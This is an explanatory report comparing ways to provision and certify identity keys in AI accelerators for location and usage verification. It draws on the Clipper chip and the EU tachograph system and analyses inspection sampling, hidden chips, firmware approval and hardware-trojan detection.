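In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., cited Clipper as a warning in a company blog post. A Chinese regulator had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese while US lawmakers were considering tracking requirements.

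Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that Clipper created central weaknesses that adversaries could exploit, and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence. It concludes that building a backdoor or remote off switch into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia contrasts these features with optional software that the customer controls.

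This is a reasonable argument against storing copies of secret keys, but the post never mentions location checks or the Chip Security Act. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* applies the comparison directly to the bill and claims that the 1994 flaw allowed unauthorized access through Clipper's backdoor. That conflicts with Denning and Smid's account, in which the flaw could have kept the government out. Android's leaked batch keys are better evidence that copied keys can get out.

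The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, rejects the comparison. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* gives three reasons:

- **Hardware.** Clipper required a new chip, whereas timing a signed reply needs only a software update. This is true of chips that already have a suitable identity key, as Nvidia's do, but perhaps not of every in-house chip.
- **Access to data.** Clipper existed to make private calls readable, while a location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. This is the strongest of the three reasons, since the chip only has to sign a random number.
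- **Control.** Clipper was a classified government program, whereas companies would run the location checks openly and notify the government only if they found evidence of diversion. That may reassure customers who fear surveillance, but it does not help an inspector who distrusts a developer's reports about its own chips.

CAIS Action Fund also overstates its case when it writes that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch.

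The comparison with Clipper would be fair if an authority injected identity keys into AI chips and kept copies, because a thief or a government could then impersonate the chips. The comparison is much weaker if the authority collects only public keys. Even then, some foreign buyers might avoid the chips, as NIST conceded they might with Clipper. Nvidia now seems willing to take that risk. In 2025 it defended software that customers could choose to use, but its location tool is to become mandatory for some foreign customers.

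## The EU tachograph: a public authority certifies devices that report use and location

The digital tachograph is a recorder in the cab of a truck or bus. It logs when the driver drives, works and rests, and newer versions also log satellite positions. European Union (EU) inspectors use the logs to enforce limits on driving hours. Because the company being inspected owns the device and keeps it in its vehicle, the tachograph signs its logs with a private key, and a government authority certifies the matching public key. Unlike the Clipper agencies, the authority does not need a copy of the private key.

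The system has run for about two decades. Its first rules for certificates came from the *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy* (2004), a policy from the nuclear safeguards unit of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The driving-time rules cover goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes and vehicles built for more than nine people. Since July 2026 they have also covered some lighter vehicles, according to the Council of the European Union.

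### From the European root to the cab

*Common Security Mechanisms*, a technical appendix to the EU's tachograph regulation that the UK also keeps in its own law, divides the work among three levels. These are the rules for the second generation, the "smart" tachograph:

| Level | Who creates the key pair | What the private key signs | How long it is in use | Life of its certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
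| Europe | European Root Certification Authority (ERCA) | National authorities' certificates | 17 years | 34 years, 3 months |
| Country | National certificate authority (CA) | Vehicle units' certificates | 2 years | 17 years, 3 months |
| Vehicle unit (the recorder) | Manufacturer | Driving logs | Until its certificate expires | 15 years, 3 months |

A CA's certificate has to last for as long as the CA uses its key, plus the life of the last certificate it signs:

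*2 years + 15 years, 3 months = 17 years, 3 months*

*17 years + 17 years, 3 months = 34 years, 3 months*

AI chips could use certificates that expire much sooner. If a chip's certificate lasted six years and a national CA used each key for two years, the CA's own certificate would need to last only eight years.

Each country writes its own policy, which ERCA reviews. Bakker (2024) wrote the Dutch policy, *The Netherlands' Member State Authority (NL-MSA) Certificate Policy*, for the country's transport inspectorate. In *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs* (2025), ERCA confirmed that the final version conforms to two European policies, one for each generation of tachograph. This approval of a document is not evidence that anyone inspected a factory.

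*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016) requires a separate security certification for the vehicle unit, the tachograph cards, the motion sensor and any external satellite receiver. The certification uses Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories test products against written security requirements.

### The manufacturer makes the keys

For each second-generation unit, the manufacturer generates two key pairs, one for recognizing cards and one for signing logs. It sends the public keys to the national CA, which returns the certificates, so nobody has to carry a private key from the authority to the factory. For first-generation units, a manufacturer, a specialist contractor or a government authority could generate the key pair. A private key might therefore have to be moved, and whoever handled it had to keep it confidential in transit.

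The national CA controls certification and keeps the register linking each certificate to its intended unit. The manufacturer controls installation and could know the private keys. The trucking company has none of these powers over the unit's identity.

However, the CA depends on the manufacturer to tell it where each key went. In the first generation, a manufacturer could request certificates before it knew which units would receive them. These certificates carried a request number, and the manufacturer later reported which unit had received which key. This was convenient for production lines, but it meant the CA certified keys before any unit held them. A dishonest manufacturer could have put a certified key on a laptop and reported a unit that did not exist.

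Some secrets do travel from the authorities to the factory. They protect the link between the vehicle unit and the motion sensor, which tells the unit whether the truck is moving. In the first generation, ERCA generates two secrets and combines them into a master key with XOR, the operation that Clipper used:

*K = K₁ ⊕ K₂*

A vehicle unit needs the key *K* to pair with a new sensor, and it works out *K* from two parts, *K₁* and *K₂*. The national CA sends *K₁* to manufacturers, who put it in every vehicle unit, and has *K₂* put in the cards it issues to workshops. A trucking company therefore can't pair its own sensor without a workshop card. In second-generation tachographs, a workshop card's certificate lasts one year, so a workshop needs a new card every year.

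### What a leaked key would expose

If the private key of one vehicle unit leaked, someone could sign false logs in that unit's name. The national CA could not send the truck a replacement key, because the rules forbid changing a unit's keys on the road. The manufacturer can change them during a repair, but only in a secure environment that it controls.

A thief with a national CA's key could certify units that do not exist. Because each key has a two-year limit, at most 100,000 genuine units would depend on the stolen key in a country that certifies 50,000 a year. The CA could use its records to tell their certificates from the thief's, but an officer who checked only the signatures could not. Rejecting every certificate under that key would also make the genuine units useless as evidence until someone replaced them or their keys. Google faces a similar choice when it decides whether to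 revoke a batch key that many Android phones share.

A stolen root key would be worse still, since the thief could invent a whole national authority.

Old keys also remain in use for a long time. A first-generation certificate does not need an expiration date, and that generation uses 1,024-bit RSA signatures, which cryptographers no longer consider strong enough. Second-generation units also contain first-generation keys to work with older cards.

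### One log, from the wheels to the roadside

Suppose a truck drives from Rotterdam to Lyon and French police stop it near the end of the trip.

1. In Rotterdam, the driver puts a personal card into the vehicle unit. The card and the unit exchange certificates, and each signs a random number from the other.
2. The motion sensor reports that the truck is moving, and the unit records driving time for that driver.
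3. When the truck stands still, the driver tells the unit whether this is rest or other work, such as unloading.
4. The unit stores the truck's satellite position after every three hours of accumulated driving, a requirement that appears on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws.
5. The officer inserts a control card and downloads the log. The unit signs the data, and the file includes its certificate and the national CA's.
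6. The officer's equipment, which already has ERCA's public key, checks both certificates and then the signature on the log.

The last step proves that someone with a certified unit's private key signed this log and that nobody has altered it since. The log could still be wrong if the sensor misreported the truck's movements, the driver chose the wrong activity or the satellite signal was fake.

The satellite position is also weaker evidence than a ping, because the unit signs whatever position its receiver reports, whereas a landmark server itself measures the reply time. Successive recorded positions can also be far apart, since a truck averaging 80 km per hour covers 240 km in three hours.

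Newer units can send some data by radio to a roadside officer, whose control card decrypts the data and checks that it is authentic. Officers use the data to decide which trucks to stop. CSET proposes a similar role for pings.

### Valid signatures on false logs

Inspectors find many problems with tachographs. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers 2021 and 2022, when they checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and 84,128 companies at their premises. They found about 3.03 million offences, of which 12% (roughly 360,000) concerned the recording equipment, up from 9% in the previous two years.

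Not all of these were fraud, because the category includes malfunctioning equipment. In national figures for roadside checks, which list the two separately, malfunctions made up about 6% of offences, and deliberate misuse or manipulation also made up about 6%, up from 4%.

The European Commission's figures have no category for stolen or forged keys. Key theft could go uncounted, since a log signed with a copied key would pass the roadside check. But a trucking company has easier ways to cheat. A magnet can make the motion sensor report a standstill, so that the unit records a moving truck as parked and signs that record with its genuine key. The false standstill also stops the count of driving time, so the unit may not store the next position.

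A tachograph can produce a false log even when its key is secure and nobody has tampered with it. According to the European Commission, authorities found that drivers often record unloading as rest instead of "other work". The unit is genuine and the signature is valid, but the log is wrong because the driver pressed the wrong button, on purpose or not.

Missing records are another problem. Offences concerning records of driving time were the largest category, at 27%, and missing records of other work accounted for another 10%. A signature does not help detect a trip that the unit never recorded or an AI chip that the developer never listed.

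In an AI chip, the counter that adds up operations has the same role as a tachograph's motion sensor. It can sit on the same silicon as the key, so it should be harder to disturb from outside. But a developer that writes the chip's firmware could make the counter misreport without touching the hardware.

### What an authority for AI chips could copy

The tachograph's rules are public, so anyone can look up who may generate a key, who certifies it and how long the certificate lasts. Google has not published equivalent rules for its TPUs. Publishing them would let outsiders see where the developer could cheat, without revealing any private keys.

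The national CAs also show how several governments can share one system. They share a root, so an officer can check a unit that a foreign authority certified. About 29% of the vehicles that inspectors checked at the roadside came from another European country. A country must keep its signing keys for vehicle units and drivers' cards separate, and it needs the vehicle unit key only if it has to certify units. Similarly, only a few countries would need to certify AI chips, perhaps those where final testing takes place.

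Routine inspection could carry over as well. EU countries must check at least 3% of drivers' working days, and on average they check 4.7%. A sample of that size could be quite effective for AI chips. Suppose that 100 of a developer's 200,000 listed chips have false identities. If an inspector visited and tested a random 3% of the list, or 6,000 chips, the chance of missing all 100 would be about

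*0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*,

or 5%. She would have to choose the chips herself and test each one while it was disconnected from other machines. The sample would also miss any chips that were not on the list.

Inspectors seem to find offences more often at companies' premises (3.81 per 100 working days) than at the roadside (2.11). The European Commission concludes that site visits are more efficient, though part of the difference could arise because inspectors visit companies they already suspect.

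A legal duty to inspect does not guarantee enough inspectors. Six countries missed the 3% minimum in 2021 and 2022. The number of officers trained to analyze digital tachograph records fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analyzing them fell from 13,031 to 8,336. AI chips are in far fewer places than trucks, which should make inspection easier, but the inspectors would need more specialized skills.

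### Trucking companies do not design their recorders

The tachograph system's dependence on manufacturers is tolerable because they do not run the trucks. A manufacturer sells to many trucking companies and gains little by helping one of them cheat. If caught, it could lose its approval, and its customers could buy from a competitor. None of this applies to a developer that makes AI chips for its own data centers.

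If a public authority certified TPU keys under the current tachograph rules, Google would still provision the keys and report which chip held each one. The authority would know only what Google told it about the chips, unless it also got a list of public keys directly from the test contractor.

Certification would also be harder to keep up to date. A vehicle unit does a narrow job and can stay in a truck for 15 years, while Google releases new TPUs every year or two. A laboratory could perhaps certify a small block such as Caliptra once and accept it in several generations of chips, but it would still have to examine how each new chip connects that block to the chip's operation counter.

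The countries in the tachograph system also accept a root key that the European Commission controls. The United States and China have no such common authority. If they wanted to monitor each other's AI chips, each would probably insist on its own root key, and every chip would need a certificate from both.

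## The three arrangements compared on one in-house chip

In a hypothetical run with invented figures, a developer orders 600,000 AI accelerators of one design for its own data centers. A packaging and test contractor (OSAT) assembles 640,000 chips, and 40,000 fail final test. Each of the other 600,000 costs $10,000 to make and has one identity key. An inspector who works for neither company wants to rely on the chips' location and usage reports.

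In each arrangement, one party controls how the keys get into the chips, signs the endorsement certificates and keeps the register of genuine chips.

### Who could cheat and who would notice

| Problem | Foundry-held | Developer-held | Independent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a key | The contractor could, if it injects keys. The developer might notice reports that its chips never made. | The developer could, if it injects keys. Probably nobody outside would notice. | The authority could, if it injects keys. The developer might notice reports that its chips never made. |
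| Certifying a key that no chip holds | The contractor could. The developer would notice if it compared certificates with deliveries. | The developer could. The contractor would notice only if it saw the certificates. | The authority could. The developer or contractor would notice if it saw the register. |
| Leaving real chips off the register | The contractor could. The developer would notice, but might have asked for it. | The developer could. The contractor would notice only if it saw the register. | The authority could. So could the developer and contractor together, by hiding chips from the authority. |
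| Halting production by withholding signatures | The contractor could, but it could also just stop making chips. | Only the developer could, at its own expense. | The authority could. The developer would notice at once. |

The table simplifies the supply chain. As many as ten parties may have access to a chip before it goes into use, according to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*.

Copying matters much less if each chip generates its own key and never exports it. But *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) treats the secrecy of a chip's root secret and the faithful manufacture of the chip as separate assumptions. On-chip generation helps with secrecy only if the foundry built a random number generator that works as designed.

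Developer-held provisioning is the worst arrangement for the inspector, because the company with a reason to lie about its chips can do so without outside help. Under foundry-held provisioning, the developer would have to persuade the foundry to take part in the deception, and employees of either company could expose it. That risk may not deter everyone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the changes that let its cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

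An independent authority has no chips to hide, but it could abuse its position in other ways. If it injected the keys and kept copies, it could sign a false report that overstated the developer's computing. It could also withhold signatures to pressure the developer. If the contractor tests 2,400 good chips per working day, a refusal lasting five working days would leave 12,000 chips, worth $120 million at cost, without certificates. The developer could still use them unless the law or the chips' firmware required a certificate first.

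The size of the run, 600,000 chips, should not be an obstacle. Rambus sells a system that installs keys at factories, including contractors' sites that the customer does not trust. According to Rambus' *CryptoManager Provisioning*, the system secures more than 2 billion devices a year, and 600,000 is less than 0.03% of that. But Rambus sells to chip and device makers, and a similar firm would be independent of the developer only if someone other than the developer hired it.

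### Counting certificates against working chips

The inspector can compare the number of certificates issued, *C*, with the number of good chips the contractor counted, *G*. If *f* certificates belong to no chip and *u* good chips have no certificate, then

*C − G = f − u*.

If there are 600,200 certificates for 600,000 good chips, at least 200 identities are false. If there are only 594,000 certificates, at least 6,000 chips are missing from the register. If the totals match, the number of false identities (*f*) equals the number of missing chips (*u*), but both could still be above zero, so the inspector also needs the contractor's own list of serial numbers and public keys.

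She also needs the true value of *G*. A developer that wanted to hide 6,000 chips could ask the contractor to report them as failures. The failure rate would rise from 6.25% to 7.2%, which a bad month could also explain, and the 594,000 certificates would match the number of chips reported as passing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. That facility would receive 40,000 chips instead of the reported 46,000, unless the developer added 6,000 dummies.

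*C* also has to include the certificates from every hardware security module (HSM) that holds a copy of the signing key.

Chip counts keep changing after delivery. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, the developer would retire about 2,700 of its 600,000 chips every year. It could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere, so the inspector would also need to see the chips reported as broken.

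### What an inspection of 300 chips can find

If the developer installs those 6,000 hidden chips in its known data centers, they make up 1% of the fleet. An inspector who tests 300 installed chips at random would miss all of them with a probability of

*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05*,

or 5%. The size of the fleet hardly matters, but the share of unregistered chips does. To find at least one of 600 unregistered chips with the same confidence, she would have to test about 3,000, and for 60 she would have to test about 30,000.

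The 5% figure depends on four assumptions:

- She picks chips from the racks. A sample drawn from the register could never include an unregistered chip.
- She can enter every building. If 5,000 of the 6,000 chips are in a building she doesn't know about, her chance of missing the other 1,000 is about 60%.
- She picks chips one at a time across the whole fleet. If she instead tests all 60 chips in each of five racks, and the unregistered chips fill racks of their own, she has a 95% chance of missing them (0.99⁵).
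- No two chips share a key. If each unregistered chip had the same key as a registered one, it would pass the test. The chance that her sample would include both chips of any pair is only about 0.15%.

She also must be sure the equipment in front of her is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of the missing equipment, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

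Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that equipment works. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest a signed attestation from a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation. For an in-house chip, the attestation is reliable only if the developer has no copy of the chip's key, which it could put in a replica.

One proposal is for an inspector to request specific chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them. She could then test a chip in her own laboratory, with no connection to the developer's computers. But she can request only chips that are on the register.

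### Certificates that need two signatures

A combined design could have each chip generate its own key and require both the developer and the authority to sign its certificate. Neither would have the private key, and neither could certify a false identity alone.

As with tachographs, the authority's signature would add little if the authority relied on the developer's list. The authority could instead place a sealed device on the test floor that sends each chip a random number and records the signed answer.

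The main drawback is delay. If each signer is unavailable on 1% of days, and their outages are unrelated, both can sign on 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 98% of days. In a year of 250 working days, about five would pass without certificates. The contractor could keep testing on those days by recording the public keys and adding the certificates later. Yield would not fall, because the certificates do not have to go into the chips' fuses. The developer would lose some secrecy, since the authority would learn how many chips it makes and when.

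### A register that no one can rewrite

The developer could also enter every serial number and public key in an append-only public register built as a hash tree, similar to Apple's public list of server software. Such a register would be most useful after manufacture. If it closed when the run was complete, a developer that later moved a chip abroad could not certify a new key under that chip's number and pretend that the key had always been there. It would have to prepare any false identity before the register closed. As with OpenTitan's register, publication would not show whether each entry corresponded to a real chip.

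The register would not slow down testing or damage any chips, but it would let competitors see how many chips the developer makes. To avoid this, the developer could publish only the hash at the top of the tree each day and show the entries to the inspector in confidence. The developer still could not rewrite old entries unnoticed, but the public could no longer look for duplicate keys.

### A secret mixed from several inputs

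To guard against a weak random number generator, the chip could combine its own random number *r* with a secret *a* from the authority and a secret *b* from the developer to produce its unique device secret (UDS):

*UDS = H(r, a, b)*

*H* is a one-way function. If the developer rigged the generator to make *r* predictable, it still could not compute the UDS without *a*. XOR, which Clipper used to combine key parts, would be riskier here because the last party to contribute might learn *x*, the XOR of the other inputs. It could then submit *x ⊕ t* to make the result any number *t* it chose.

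*Secure provisioning in an untrusted environment* (Case, Covey and colleagues, 2015) describes a related, patented method. One party embeds secret values in the chips, and another adds a trust anchor, a value the chip uses to decide whom to trust. The chip then derives a signing key pair from the secret values and the trust anchor.

Mixing secrets is harder on the production line than adding signatures. Each outside secret has to reach the chip encrypted, and the chip has to store the result permanently. If this takes two extra seconds per chip, 600,000 chips need about 333 more hours of tester time. If it ruins 0.05% of them, the developer loses 300 chips, or $3 million. The method does not protect against firmware that can read the finished UDS and send it out.

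### When the inspector trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, is a design for AI chips whose reports even rival states could trust. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip and signs reports. The enclosure would wipe the signing key if someone broke into it. All parties would have to be satisfied with how the supply chain was monitored.

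Aarne and Petrie add rules for producing the security processors. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each one, and representatives of the major blocs of countries would watch the factories. Chips would go to test sites at random, so an attacker could not steer altered ones to a corrupt site. If one of three sites were corrupt, 10 altered chips would all go there by chance only about once in 59,000 tries. Aarne and Petrie also want to distribute finished devices randomly among customers so that nobody can buy a whole altered batch. That would not help with an in-house run, which has only one customer.

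If two blocs could not agree on a security processor, each could supply one, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which would add $300 million to this $6 billion run. Petrie and Aarne also estimate that chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

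*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues consider key management when the inspector trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer. Someone still has to generate the keys securely and stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates. They conclude that preventing that abuse requires a way to revoke keys. For a developer's own chips, someone else would have to control revocation, since the developer could decline to revoke its own key.

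They also warn that a security block could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip. An accelerator could contain a functioning copy of Caliptra that signs figures from a counter unconnected to the real computation.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to avoid relying on the AI chip's own identity key. It assumes that a country cannot trust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. Devices from separate suppliers would record the data passing between AI chips, and each side would check samples on hardware it trusted. If this worked, it would matter much less who installed the AI chips' identity keys. But it would require guarded buildings and regular inspections of the cabling, and it could not monitor an undeclared data center.

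### Taking sampled chips apart

An inspector could also check whether the foundry built the agreed circuits. Baker and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of chips, removing their layers one by one and scanning each layer with an electron microscope. This destroys the chips and could be slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To save time, laboratories could work on different layers of several copies at once, or scan only the security block.

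Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of about one finished device in 1,000, with detailed imaging of some or all of that sample. Imaging all 600 sampled chips in this run would destroy $6 million worth. If 1,000 of the 600,000 chips had altered circuits, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*,

or 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 1,800 chips. A change to the masks would be much easier to catch because it would be in every chip, so one thorough examination could reveal it.

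But even a thorough examination can miss a change. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) compared chip layouts with electron-microscope images for four generations of manufacturing technology. According to Electronics For You, the team found every change in the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometer chips but missed some in the 28-nanometer chip. They also wrongly flagged 500 of more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small building blocks of a circuit. At that rate, a security block with 300,000 cells would produce about 100 false alarms. Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says better microscopes and a clean room could improve the results. However, AI accelerators have much finer features than any of these chips.

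Careful design does not rule out tampering either. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometer chip layouts against three attackers. Even the best-defended layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that no single technique protects chip production well enough. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips, and suggests neutral third-party verification authorities.

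### A genuine key can sign a false report

Even if every chip has its own key, nobody has a copy and the register is complete, the developer still writes the firmware that counts operations. A chip's genuine key will sign whatever count that firmware reports, so none of the three provisioning arrangements prevents the developer from reporting a false count.

Flawed firmware can also expose a key that was safe when the chip left the factory. AMD keeps the root key for its server processors in HSMs. On one generation, however, researchers used software alone to extract the seed from which a chip derives its attestation keys. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the seed let them forge attestation reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. The attack combined several flaws, and a patch has since fixed the first one.

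Someone other than the developer therefore has to approve the firmware. Petrie and Aarne give a short program that a chip could use to enforce this. It hashes the firmware, counts valid signatures from different approved signers and accepts the update if at least *k* of the *n* approved signers have signed.

The choice of rule affects how quickly the developer can fix a security flaw. Suppose the developer, the authority and an outside laboratory each have a 95% chance of signing an urgent update within a day, independently of each other:

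| Signatures required | Chance of approval within a day | Who could act without whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | 99% | Any two could overrule the third |
| Developer and authority | 90% | Neither could act without the other |
| All three | 86% | Any one could block an update |

Requiring both the developer and the authority to approve firmware seems the best of these arrangements for an in-house chip. The developer alone could not install firmware that misreports usage, and the authority could not impose its own firmware on the developer. However, one in ten emergency updates would take more than a day.

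A signature proves that someone approved an update, but it is harder to prove that they never approved a different one. Petrie and Aarne think proving that would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signer's key. A simpler safeguard would be for the inspector to reject reports from any firmware not on a public list.

The authority also has to know what it is approving. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could jointly simulate a compliant start-up in a protected computing environment and record the hashes it should produce. This would give the inspector reference values without revealing the developer's private code. Someone would still have to review the code that counts operations.

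The developer could keep most of its firmware secret and free to change by putting the operation counter and the signing code in a small, separate block. The authority would then need to review only that block's firmware and confirm that the counter receives signals from the real computation.

Measurements from outside the chip offer a check that does not depend on its firmware. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing a data center's declared work with its power use. If signed reports show 10,000 chips running at half capacity while the site draws as much electricity as it would at full load, the inspector has reason to investigate, even though every signature is valid.
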